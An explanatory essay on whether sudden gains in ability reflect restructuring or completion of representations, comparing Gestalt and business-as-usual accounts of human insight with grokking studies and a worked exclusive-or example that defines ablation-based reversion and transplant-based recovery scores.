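# Restructuring or Completion: How to Tell Whether a Neural Network Reorganized Its Representations or Gained a Missing Part

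## Two explanations of a sudden gain in ability

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers through repeated small corrections. Networks sometimes gain an ability abruptly during training, failing at a task for a long time and then, within a comparatively short time, getting it right almost always. One explanation is restructuring, in which parts that the network already had take on new roles or new relations to one another. Another is completion, in which the network had nearly everything it needed and training added the missing part. The graph of performance can look the same in both cases, but the explanations differ in what the network contained just before the jump, which was an almost finished mechanism under completion and a differently organized one under restructuring.

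Psychologists have debated the same two explanations in human problem solving for about a century. A small puzzle can illustrate the disagreement.

### The matchstick equation

In one matchstick puzzle, the task is to make the false equation VI = VI + VI true by moving a single stick. People tend to start with the numerals, but no move among them works. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which turns the plus into a second equals sign and gives VI = VI = VI.

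Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, used this equation in one of their experiments and traced its difficulty to two habits from school arithmetic: leaving the operators unchanged and expecting an equation to state a calculation, not just that a thing equals itself. They also asked why people who eventually solve the problem get stuck at all, since they were by definition "competent to solve it".

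The Gestalt psychologists, a school that arose in Germany in the early twentieth century, answered that the solver has to reorganize the problem. Max Wertheimer, one of the founders, described a solver who is at first blind to the problem's structure and then comes to see how everything in it fits together. His son Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, explains that the solver then views each part by its "place, role, and function" within the problem. In one of his examples, you have five pieces of gold chain, each with three links, and want a single chain of fifteen links. A jeweler charges two dollars for every link he has to cut and solder. Joining the pieces end to end seems to require four cuts, which would cost eight dollars, but the jeweler asks for six. He cuts all three links of one piece and uses them to join the other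 four. The solution adds no materials but changes the role of one piece, whose links now connect the others.

Karl Duncker, Wertheimer's student, wrote that the moment of the "Aha!" is always also a moment of "sudden restructuring" (quoted in Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019, *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*). Later psychologists have separated restructuring from the Aha! experience. *Restructuring processes and Aha! experiences in insight problem solving* (Wiley and Danek, 2024) describes one line of research that defines insight by restructuring and another that emphasizes the Aha! experience.

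Wolfgang Köhler, who tested chimpanzees, gave a criterion for insight in his 1925 book *The Mentality of Apes*: "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field", as opposed to a string of lucky movements. His famous case doesn't fit this criterion neatly. A chimpanzee named Sultan spent over an hour trying to reach fruit beyond the bars of his cage with two hollow bamboo rods, each too short. Köhler put a finger into the open end of one rod as a hint, but this had no effect and he gave up. Within about five minutes, according to the keeper, Sultan was playing with the rods, happened to hold them in a straight line, pushed the thinner into the thicker and ran to the bars to pull in a banana. Köhler granted that an accident had helped, but he thought the important thing was that Sultan then used the double stick with evident purpose and put it back together when it came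 apart.

A skeptic could argue that Sultan already had the goal, the rods and the habit of reaching with them, and lacked only the fact that the rods fit together. Once he learned it, nothing else needed to change. This is the rival explanation in its simplest form, and it fits the "business-as-usual" theory in psychology, which holds that insight is ordinary incremental thinking. *Insight problem solving is not that special* (Salmon-Mordekovich and Leikin, 2023) describes a long conflict between this theory and the "special-process" theory, which posits a unique unconscious mechanism.

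The matchstick equation does not settle which explanation is right. In the experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, 43% of 61 students solved it within five minutes. The experimenters then told those who were still stuck that they could change the operators too, and two minutes later that they could change only the operators. By the ninth minute, 80% had solved it. The hints may have supplied a missing piece, but everyone who was still stuck got them, so it is unclear how many would have succeeded with four more minutes and no help. A Gestalt psychologist could also say that the hint changes how solvers can use the plus sign, without adding a stick or any new arithmetic. In some other puzzles, the obvious missing fact helps little. The nine-dot problem requires the solver to draw four connected straight lines through a square of nine dots, and the lines must extend outside the square. Wertheimer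 remarks that telling people this does not help much on its own.

It is hard to make further progress on this argument by studying people, because nobody can directly inspect how a solver represents the problem, but researchers can read and change every number in a neural network.

### What there is to look at in a network

In its simplest form, a network is a stack of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the layer above. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that flow through the units are called activations and change with each input.

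Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, computes an error called the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is called a step, and a run can take thousands or millions of steps. A network can get a perfect score on its training examples by memorizing them, so researchers test it on examples kept out of training, called test data or validation data. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can examine the network before, during and after a jump.

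Single activations rarely mean much, so researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, if a layer's activations shift in the same direction whenever the input number is odd, that direction represents oddness. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation, such as computing features of a sum from features of the two numbers being added. To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means they remove or neutralize it, for example by setting its activations to zero, and observe what the network does without it.

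### Grokking

The best-known sudden gain in a small network is grokking, in which accuracy on the test data rises long after accuracy on the training data is perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained networks with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. Their main example was division modulo 97, in which the numbers wrap around after 97 as the hours on a clock do after 12. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about size and order only from the equations. It trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the other half.

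Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under a thousand steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little improvement until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. The settings of this run were chosen to show how late the improvement can begin. With more training data, the two accuracy curves run close together. On a different task, combining rearrangements of five objects, cutting the training data by 1% when the network had only 25–30% of the table lengthened the typical wait by 40–50%.

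The gain may be less sudden than it looks. The rise between 100,000 and a million steps looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, but those steps make up nine tenths of the run. So the comparison with the matchstick puzzle, in which a person fails for a long time and then suddenly understands, needs some caution.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered a similar network, describes what happens inside the network during the wait. In his account, the network first memorizes, and circuits for the general solution start to form while it is still memorizing. The two solutions compete, the general one gradually becomes dominant, and the network finally discards the memorized one. Test accuracy changes abruptly even though the underlying change is gradual. On this account, training builds a new mechanism and the old one falls out of use, so grokking is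 replacement and fits neither of the two explanations this section began with.

The delay also occurs where there is hardly anything to reorganize. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which fits one weight to each input variable and has no internal layers. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Guided by this explanation, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-style data. They attribute the especially dramatic grokking on such data to the learning of representations, so internal change may well contribute there, but a late rise in test accuracy is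 not by itself evidence of it.

### Five parts and one steep curve

There is a more general reason why a performance curve cannot settle the question, and it takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a task needs five parts, each part works with probability p on a given attempt, and the parts work or fail independently. The whole succeeds only when all five do:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^5$$

The success rate is 0.03 at p = 0.5, 0.17 at p = 0.7, 0.59 at p = 0.9, and 0.90 at p = 0.98. The slope of the curve is 5p⁴, so an extra percentage point in every part adds about a third of a point to the success rate at p = 0.5 and more than three points at p = 0.9. If p rises steadily, an observer who sees only the success rate sees a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. The cause is joint improvement, in which all five parts get better together, with no part arriving last and no reorganization.

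Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, offer a slightly different version of the calculation. In their toy model there are n basic abilities, and at each time step the learner acquires each missing one with probability p and never loses it again. The probability that it has all of them by time t is

$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 0.1 and five abilities, this gives 0.12 after 10 steps, 0.52 after 20 and 0.93 after 40. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, with a rising quantity in place of p, but it describes a different process. In any single run of this model, each ability arrives all at once, and one last ability normally completes the set. The smooth curve appears only as an average over many runs. The same equation therefore fits both a single network whose parts all improve together and the average of many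 networks that each gained a missing part at a particular moment.

The experiment in the same paper fits the missing-part explanation better. Image-generating networks were trained on simple pictures that varied in shape, color and size, with some combinations, including the small blue triangle, left out of the training data. The networks got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the data. Color held them back because most of the training pictures were red, and they became able to draw small blue triangles only around the fortieth pass, quite suddenly. But each skill was measured by running classifiers on the finished pictures, which shows which skill came late but not whether the network had to build something new for color or connect a representation of color that it already had.

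How steep the rise looks also depends on the scoring. When Okawa and colleagues averaged the three skills instead of multiplying them, progress looked smooth, and they considered that smoothness deceptive. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) reports the opposite criticism, that some abilities which seem to appear abruptly in larger language models are a mirage, because a finer measure, such as the number of edits needed to turn an output into the right answer, improves gradually with size. Either side may be right about its own measure, but the network is the same however it is scored.

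The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If all five parts fail on the same inputs, the success rate is p and the steepness disappears. If the parts interfere with each other, the success rate falls below the product. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a study of language models, therefore uses the product of single-skill accuracies as its reference when testing pairs of skills for interference, and counts a pair as interfering only when the effect holds in at least two of three random repetitions. If a network's parts all work well singly but badly together, the problem is in the relations among them. A later jump could then come from a change in those relations, which is restructuring, or from a single addition. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, shows mathematically for a simplified class of networks that a combination can fail even when the network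 has learned the premises, and that one linking fact can suddenly make many new inferences available.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can look for more direct evidence to choose between the two explanations. One kind is geometry, the pattern of distances and angles among a network's internal responses to different inputs. Restructuring should change that pattern, while an added part could leave most of it alone. But geometry can be misleading. Quanta Magazine describes networks that arrange numbers on the same kind of circle and then add them by different algorithms. Researchers can also trace circuits across training checkpoints, which can show whether the later ability reuses earlier circuits, gives them a new role, or does without them.

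The remaining kind is intervention. Besides ablating components, researchers can transplant weights or activations from a late checkpoint into an early one and measure how much of the ability transfers. In the five-part example, a network with four parts at 0.98 and the fifth absent goes from zero success to 0.90 when it receives the fifth, whereas a network with all five parts at 0.5 goes only from 0.03 to 0.06 when one part is raised to 0.98. The two networks would respond very differently to the transplant despite having almost the same curve. A transplant that adds little ability does not distinguish joint improvement from restructuring, because in both cases the other parts are not ready for the new one.

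## How restructuring has been measured in people

Psychologists have looked for restructuring in how people rate, describe and look at a problem while working on it, because they cannot transplant part of one solver's mind into another's. Much of this research starts from a theory by Stellan Ohlsson, who tried to restate the Gestalt idea in terms of specific mental processes.

### Ohlsson's representational change theory

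On this theory, people interpret a new problem using past experience. Knoblich and colleagues explain that the first interpretation activates only some of what a person knows, and this active knowledge determines which solutions the person considers. If none of them works, the person reaches an impasse and does not know what to try next. Changing the interpretation can activate different knowledge and bring a workable solution to mind.

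In a 1992 chapter, Ohlsson named three ways a solver's interpretation of a problem can change. In elaboration, the solver adds information, for example by noticing something they had overlooked. In re-encoding, the solver reinterprets something that was already there. In Duncker's candle problem, for example, people have to mount a candle on a wall using tacks and a box, and they succeed once they see the box as a shelf rather than a container. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about what a solution has to look like, such as that the plus sign in an equation must stay a plus sign.

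Elaboration makes restructuring hard to distinguish from completion. If a solver notices the one fact it lacked, as the skeptic supposes Sultan did with his rods, Ohlsson would count this as a change of representation, but it is also completion. An experiment that aims to rule out completion would therefore have to show that the existing parts took on new roles or relations, not just that the representation changed.

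Knoblich and colleagues made the theory precise enough to predict which matchstick equations are hard. Two of their problems, IV = III + III and XI = III + III, have the same solution, VI = III + III. The solver fixes the first by moving the upright stick from the left of the V to its right, and the second by sliding one stick of the X to make a V. Both moves change the value of a numeral, but IV splits into two familiar symbols, while X splits into two slanted sticks that mean nothing on their own. The theory predicts that the X is harder to break up, and that this extra difficulty disappears after one encounter, because a person who has broken up an X once can do it again. The results of four experiments agreed with these predictions. They are good evidence that the equations are hard because of how people represent them, but they don't show how the representation changes when someone succeeds.

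### Explanations without restructuring

Otto Selz, a German psychologist, proposed in the 1910s and 1920s that thinking consists of completing a knowledge complex, a set of items a person knows and the relations among them. A task presents such a complex with one item missing. For example, the question "What kind of thing is a dog?" contains "dog" and the relation "is a kind of", and you recall the missing item, "animal". When people can't recall an answer, Selz thought, they retrieve a method that fits the task and apply it.

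The Gestalt psychologists objected that Selz's account describes only the easy part of thinking. According to Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, they saw thinking as an effort to understand a situation as a whole, and regarded recombining what one has learned as mere reproduction. In one of Wertheimer's problems, the solver must find the area of a triangle with a right angle at the top and two equal sides of known length s. Most people recall that the area is half the base times the height, so they try to find the base and height, which takes some work. But if you turn the triangle onto one of its equal sides, you can see that it is half of a square, so its area is s²/2. The person who completes the familiar formula is filling in the wrong gap. Selz could answer that the successful solver also completes something known, the fact that a diagonal cuts a square in half. I think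 the real disagreement is about what makes the solver switch from one complex to the other, which Selz's account leaves to the retrieval of a suitable method.

The American psychologist Robert Weisberg argues that a switch of this kind needs no special process. In his view, people search their memory for similar problems, try what they find, learn from the failures and try again. In a 1981 study, he and Joseph Alba told people working on the nine-dot problem to draw lines outside the square, and found that this did not immediately produce the solution. If a false assumption about the square had been the only obstacle, removing it should have been enough. Bilalić and colleagues think the instruction does restructure the problem, but that people still need several steps of ordinary thinking to solve it. The result fits both interpretations, because it shows only that the instruction was insufficient.

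Weisberg accepts that restructuring happens. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, he distinguished it from discontinuity, a break in the solver's approach, and sorted 24 supposed insight problems into 15 pure insight problems, 5 hybrids and 4 that involve discontinuity alone. In his later theory, summarized in *The Aha! moment* (2021), restructuring is still the distinguishing feature of insight but depends mainly on conscious, ordinary operations.

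Öllinger and Knoblich point out in *Psychological Research on Insight Problem Solving* that many insight problems are very hard despite having few possible moves. This is hard to explain by search alone, because a problem should then get harder as the number of possible moves grows. The equation VI = VI + VI contains only thirteen sticks, yet fewer than half of the students in the experiment by Bilalić and colleagues solved it in five minutes. Something must have kept the others from considering certain moves. But search may still matter once those moves are available. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports an experiment with 168 people in which a hint about how to search and a hint about how to represent the problem each did little alone, but together raised the solution rate.

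### Three claims that need separate evidence

Ash, Cushen and Wiley (2009), in *Obstacles in Investigating the Role of Restructuring in Insightful Problem Solving*, identify three assumptions behind theories of restructuring and argue that each needs empirical support:

- Representational difficulty: the problem is hard because people start with an unsuitable representation of it.
- Representational change: people solve it by changing that representation.
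- Discontinuity: progress toward the solution is abrupt, without a steady approach.

One of these assumptions can hold without the others. A person might start with a bad representation and improve it gradually, or suddenly remember a missing fact without having misunderstood anything. The matchstick predictions concern difficulty, as does Duncker's finding that more people solve the candle problem when the box is empty, which makes its role as a container less prominent. To test the other two assumptions, researchers have to observe the representation while it changes.

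### Rating how ideas are related

In 1994, Durso, Rea and Dayton made an early attempt to measure restructuring in *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*. They wanted evidence of restructuring other than the solution itself, because if solving a problem is the only sign that people have restructured it, restructuring cannot explain how they solved it. Their puzzle was a short story in which a man orders water in a bar, the bartender responds by aiming a shotgun at him, and the man says "Thank you" and leaves. People could ask yes-or-no questions for up to two hours to work out why. The answer is that the man had hiccups and the fright cured them.

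Afterwards, six people who had solved the puzzle and six who had failed rated how closely related 14 words were, in all 91 possible pairs. A program called Pathfinder turned each group's average ratings into a graph, with the words as points and the strongest relations as links. It compares each direct link with the indirect paths between the same two words, and computes the length of a path from the lengths w of its k links:

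$$W(P) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

For ratings that give only an order, the suitable setting for r is infinity, which makes a path as long as its longest link. Pathfinder then drops a direct link if some detour consists entirely of shorter links. The distances in the two groups' graphs had a correlation of zero. The solvers' graph centered on "remedy" and "relieved", and the other group's graph centered on words from the story, such as "man" and "bartender".

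Durso and colleagues also ran the closest experiment in this literature to a transplant. They let six more people work on the puzzle for ten minutes and then told them the answer. These people reported an "aha!", but their graph correlated 0.38 with that of the people who had failed and only 0.13 with that of the solvers, and it had no link between "surprise" and "remedy". Apparently, learning the missing fact had not given them the solvers' organization. This result is only suggestive, because the groups were tiny, the difference between the two correlations was only marginally significant, and the solvers may have spent far longer on the puzzle. The graphs also compare different people after they had worked on the puzzle, so they do not show anyone's representation changing.

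In a second experiment, Durso and colleagues followed ten people over time. They rated 12 pairs of words before hearing the story, after hearing it, every ten minutes while they worked on it, and after solving it. Two of the pairs, "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you", had been linked only in the solvers' graph. Ratings of these pairs rose to an intermediate level well before people found the solution, then rose again when they found it.

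### Averages and hints

A group's average can change gradually even when each person changes suddenly. For example, ten people might each look at the plus sign 10% of the time until they suddenly switch to 50%. If one person switches in each tenth of the session, the group's average rises steadily from 14% to 50%. In Okawa and colleagues' model, each ability appeared all at once, but the average over many learners was smooth for the same reason.

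Bilalić and colleagues repeat a criticism by Patrick Cushen and Jennifer Wiley that the 1994 study by Durso and colleagues could have averaged away sudden changes. But Durso and colleagues also counted individuals. Eight of the ten moved toward the solution in the early period and nine moved when they solved it, so at least seven moved in both. A single jump cannot explain movement in both periods, but two jumps might, since there were two critical pairs and a person could have connected one early and the other late.

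The ratings may also have changed what they were meant to measure. Danek, Williams and Wiley (2018), in *Closing the gap*, note that two thirds of the repeated pairs contained words related to the solution, which could have worked as hints. Cushen and Wiley tested this possibility in 2012 with the Triangle of Circles, a puzzle in which people rearrange circles to turn a triangle upside down. Some participants repeatedly rated the importance of every circle, while others rated only a selection, mostly the important ones. Cushen and Wiley classed 68% of the individual patterns as sudden and 32% as incremental, and the incremental pattern was more common among people who rated only the selection. So asking people to rate mainly the important parts can make the change look more gradual, perhaps because it helps to bring the change about.

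Danek and colleagues used 18 magic tricks instead of a single puzzle. Thirty students watched each trick three times and tried to work out how it was done. Before the first viewing and after each one, they rated how important six verbs were to the solution. In one trick, a wine glass vanishes under a cloth because the magician secretly turns it over, so the critical verb was "flip". Only one verb in each set described the true method, and people solved the tricks about as often as in earlier studies without ratings, which makes it less likely that the verbs helped them much.

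A rise of at least two inches on a five-inch scale between consecutive viewings counted as sudden. Of 208 correct solutions, 14% showed a sudden rise and 10% an incremental one. The remaining three quarters were flat, falling or irregular. Many people with flat ratings may have seen the answer on the first viewing, since their ratings were already high by then. The falling ratings, 23% of correct solutions, are harder to explain, although some of these people may have found a different method that also counted as correct. The ratings are clearly an imperfect record of how people understood the tricks. With only three ratings after the trick began, a steady change during one viewing would also have looked sudden.

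### Following the eyes

Eye movements give a more continuous record without questions during the task. In a 2001 study of 24 people working on III = III + III, Knoblich, Ohlsson and Gary Raney found that solvers and non-solvers both began by looking mainly at the numerals. Only the solvers shifted toward the operators, in the last third of the session. But a third of a five-minute session is more than a minute and a half, long enough for the shift to have been gradual.

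Bilalić and colleagues divided each person's session on VI = VI + VI into ten equal intervals. At first, people spent over three times as long looking at the numerals as at the operators. By about the 60% mark, eventual solvers were on average looking at the plus sign more than non-solvers were, and the difference kept growing. Independent raters classed 54% of the 26 people who solved the problem without hints as incremental, 27% as sudden, and the rest as neither. The gradual average was not just an artifact, because about half of these individuals also changed gradually.

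The same students also worked on VIII = VI + IV, which they could solve by changing the first numeral after the equals sign from VI to IV. This problem is not supposed to need restructuring, yet solvers also looked increasingly at the critical numeral as they approached the solution. Growing attention to the right element is therefore not specific to restructuring. VI = VI + VI differs in that people started out looking in the wrong place. The hints drew their eyes to the operators, but only two people solved the problem within 20 seconds of each hint, so looking in the right place was not enough. A person can look at a plus sign without thinking of it as two movable sticks. Ohlsson himself accepted, in a passage that Vallée-Tourangeau quotes, that a change of representation corresponds to no particular outward behavior.

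The choice of statistics can also make a sudden change look gradual. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (2023), a follow-up by the same research group, shows this using simulated data in which solvers turned to the plus sign only in the last tenth of the session. A standard analysis of variance, even with a curved term added, put the start of the rise earlier, at the 80% mark. A method that searches for change points placed it close to the end. Because the sudden shift was built into the data, this result does not support the paper's conclusion that restructuring in insight problems shows signs of suddenness. A footnote confirms that the original recordings show a gradual shift.

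A good test should therefore look at the representation as directly as possible and analyze each case before averaging. Pat, Danek and Kenett (2026) take several of these precautions in a study of magic tricks with 138 participants. They build a separate network of word relations for each person from ratings of 105 pairs, and they compare 19 solvers with 76 non-solvers and 43 people who were told the solution. This lets them examine whether being told the answer has the same effect as finding it, without relying on one average network per group.

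### Suddenness and the feeling of insight

People often treat the Aha! experience as a sign that restructuring has taken place. In *Modelling Insight as a Creative Domain*, Ormerod and Ross object that this is circular, because the feeling then serves as proof that insight solved the problem. Some people in the 1994 experiment had the feeling but not the solvers' graph, which may be a counterexample to treating the feeling as a sign of restructuring.

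The Aha! feeling is sometimes stronger when the change is sudden. Among correct solutions to the magic tricks, sudden rises came with stronger Aha! ratings than incremental ones, but ratings for flat patterns did not differ reliably from those for sudden patterns. In the matchstick experiment, the solution felt less sudden and surprising when solvers began to attend to the plus sign earlier. Cushen and Wiley found no such connection, possibly because they had only one puzzle and their question emphasized surprise.

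Lee (2015), in *Support for Gestalt Versus Business-As-Usual Theories of Insight Depends on Operational Definition*, compared the feeling of insight with another sign of it, reaching an impasse. Her team had 102 students think aloud while working on six classic problems, and coded whether they reached an impasse. Afterwards the students rated their confidence, their effort and how suddenly the solution had come. The ratings and the coded impasses gave clearly different patterns, including in how they related to working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind. Ash and Wiley, in *The nature of restructuring in insight*, and others use working memory to test whether restructuring is deliberate or automatic, so the answer can depend on which sign of insight the researcher chooses.

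Some theorists still define insight as sudden. Danek's *A new model of insight as non-monotonic problem solving* treats sudden restructuring and the Aha! experience as two components of insight, and allows for false insights. That may be reasonable for insight, but it is too narrow for restructuring. The solvers who gradually turned to the plus sign still had to give it a new role, and someone who suddenly remembers a missing fact may still see the rest of the problem as before.

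## Definitions that can be tested on a network

Ratings and eye movements can show that a solver's representation changed, but not which parts of it changed. In a network, one can define restructuring and completion by what happens to the parts, and test for both by removing parts or moving them from one network to another.

### Two ways to learn exclusive-or

In the exclusive-or task, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so the answers for the input pairs 00, 10, 01 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The task became a classic because a network whose inputs connect directly to its output cannot learn it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explain that such a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas exclusive-or requires the same answer for the pairs that have least in common, such as 00 and 11.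 Adding a layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output removes this limitation.

The hidden units in this example use a function called relu, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. At first there are two of them, and the network outputs their sum:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

This network answers 0, 1, 1, 2. It is right on three of the four pairs and wrong on 11.

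One way to fix the old network is to add a third unit, h₃ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which responds only when both inputs are 1. With an output weight of −2, it lowers the answer for input 11 by 2 and doesn't change the others. Rumelhart and his coauthors drew a similar network, in which one hidden unit detects when both inputs are on and connects to the output with a weight of −2. They also remark that the task would need no hidden units if the inputs included a third number that was 1 whenever the other two were. The old network lacks this information.

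The other fix keeps two hidden units and their output weights, but changes what the units compute:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$$

The first unit used to respond whenever x₁ was 1. Now it responds only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second unit has changed in the same way. Neither unit responds when both inputs are 1, so the sum is correct.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Old output | h₃ | Output with h₃ | u₁ | u₂ | Output of u₁ + u₂ |
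|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two solutions agree on all four input pairs, so a test on those pairs can't distinguish them. But if both inputs are ½, the network with h₃ outputs 1 and the network with the changed units outputs 0.

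Training can produce either solution. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden units on exclusive-or, using −1 and 1 as inputs instead of 0 and 1. Only 296 reached a loss close to zero, and these fell into six types. In 83 of them, the hidden units were versions of u₁ and u₂. Another 34 were versions of the network with h₃, except that a single unit, relu(x₁ + x₂), replaced h₁ and h₂. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, present the same two-unit version to students as a textbook solution. The 1,000 training runs all started from random weights, so they don't show which solution a network would reach if it could already add its inputs.

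### Four kinds of change

The definitions below are working proposals and are not standard in the field. A part is a hidden unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights. Its role is the set of inputs it responds to and the direction in which it pushes the output.

- Completion: training adds a new part while the existing parts go on doing what they did.
- Restructuring: existing parts take on new roles or new relations to one another, so that the new ability cannot be had by adding a part to the old arrangement.
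- Replacement: training builds a new mechanism and the old one falls out of use.
- Joint improvement: all the parts get better together, and no single part arrives last.

Adding h₃ is completion, because h₁ and h₂ respond to the same inputs as before and still raise the output. Changing h₁ and h₂ into u₁ and u₂ is restructuring. The definition concerns the mechanism the network actually acquired, so this change counts even though adding h₃ would also produce exclusive-or. Neither u₁ nor u₂ produces exclusive-or when added to the old network. Adding u₁, for example, gives 0, 2, 1, 2, which is worse than before. If the possibility of another repair ruled out restructuring, hardly any change would qualify, because an engineer can nearly always design an extra part that corrects a network's errors.

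Now suppose that training leaves h₁ and h₂ unchanged, builds u₁ and u₂ as two additional units, and shrinks the output weights of h₁ and h₂ to zero. The network reaches the same solution as the restructured one, but h₁ and h₂ still respond to the same inputs as before, and the output no longer depends on them. This is replacement rather than restructuring, because training built the new mechanism from additional units instead of changing h₁ and h₂.

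If the idle units later disappear, replacement produces the same final network as restructuring, so only checkpoints from the transition can distinguish the two. In replacement, those checkpoints should contain both mechanisms at once. Suppose the new pair has output weights a and the old pair has output weights 1 − a. As a rises from 0 to 1, the answers to 00, 10 and 01 stay correct, while the answer to 11 falls steadily from 2 to 0. If a researcher rounds outputs to the nearest whole number, the network gets 11 right only once a passes three quarters. Gradual replacement then looks like a sudden gain, much as in Nanda's account of grokking.

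Joint improvement can look sudden here, as it did in the five-part calculation. If every output weight in the three-unit network is set to 0.4 of its final value, the outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, which all round to 0, so half the answers are right. As the weights grow together past half their final values, the answers to 10 and 01 become correct at the same moment, even though no part was missing beforehand and every unit kept its role.

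Rumelhart and Norman used some of these words differently in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring* (1976), which divided human learning into three modes. Accretion adds facts to existing schemata, or organized units of knowledge about things such as farms or purchases. Tuning adjusts a schema without changing its basic relations, and restructuring creates new schemata. By the definitions above, creating a new schema counts as completion if the old ones stay in use and as replacement if the new one takes their place.

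One of their examples falls near the border between restructuring and completion. A person can form the concept of a rhombus by copying the schema for a square and dropping the requirement of right angles. The new schema takes most of its content from the old one, but the person can still recognize squares, so this is completion. A network could do something similar by duplicating a unit and changing only the copy.

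### Distances between hidden responses

In the example, completion moves the hidden responses to 00 and 11 slightly further apart, while restructuring merges them. The old network's responses are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are √2 apart. Adding h₃ makes them (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which are √3 apart. After restructuring, both responses are (0, 0), so the distance is 0.

Adding a missing part can change the geometry more than restructuring does. The four inputs form six pairs, and adding h₃ changes the distance in the three pairs that include 11. Restructuring changes only the distance between 00 and 11. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that adding a unit for the conjunction of the inputs "changes the similarity structure of the patterns". A researcher who counted changed distances would mistake each kind of change for the other, and a similarity measure that summarizes all the distances in one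 number could conceal which of them had changed.

Replacement can leave the critical distance unchanged. As long as the idle units h₁ and h₂ remain in the hidden layer, they still respond to 11, while u₁ and u₂ respond to neither 00 nor 11. The distance between 00 and 11 is therefore still √2, although the network now solves the task by a different mechanism.

Merging makes the old answers, 0 and 2, impossible to recover from the restructured network's hidden layer, however distance is measured. Inputs 00 and 11 produce the same hidden response, so no calculation that uses only that layer can give them different answers. In the completed network, the old answers can still be computed from the hidden layer, and ablation can restore them.

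### Removing a part

Ablating h₃ in the completed network gives the outputs 0, 1, 1, 2, and ablating u₁ in the restructured network gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Both sets of outputs are correct on three of the four pairs, but only the first ablation restores the old network's outputs.

A reversion score captures this difference. It is the share of the N test inputs on which the later network, after an ablation, gives the same answer as the earlier network:

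$$\text{reversion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{ablated}}(x_i) = f_{\text{before}}(x_i)\right]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. Removing h₃ gives 4 out of 4. Removing u₁ gives 2 out of 4, because the answers match only on 00 and 01. Removing u₂ also gives 2 out of 4.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation called circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which a piece of a network disagrees with the whole network. The reversion score instead counts agreements with an earlier network.

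A reversion score can be high even when the ablation has no effect. If training changed only 1% of the answers in a task, the later network scores 0.99 before any ablation. Reporting the score before ablation as well, or counting only the inputs whose answers changed, helps show what the ablation did. In the example, training changed only the answer to 11, so both later networks agree with the old one on three of the four inputs before ablation. Ablating h₃ raises the agreement to four, and ablating u₁ lowers it to two. On input 11 alone, ablating h₃ restores the old answer of 2, but ablating u₁ does not.

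### Moving a part

A transplant works in the opposite direction, from the later network to the earlier one. The recovery score is the share of the gain that the moved part brings with it. With A as the share of correct answers, it is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{transplant}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

In the example, A is ¾ before the change and 1 after it. Moving h₃ and its weights into the old network makes all four answers correct, so its recovery score is 1. Replacing h₁ with u₁ gives the answers 0, 1, 1, 1, which is still three correct out of four, so the score is 0. Replacing h₂ with u₂ also gives a score of 0.

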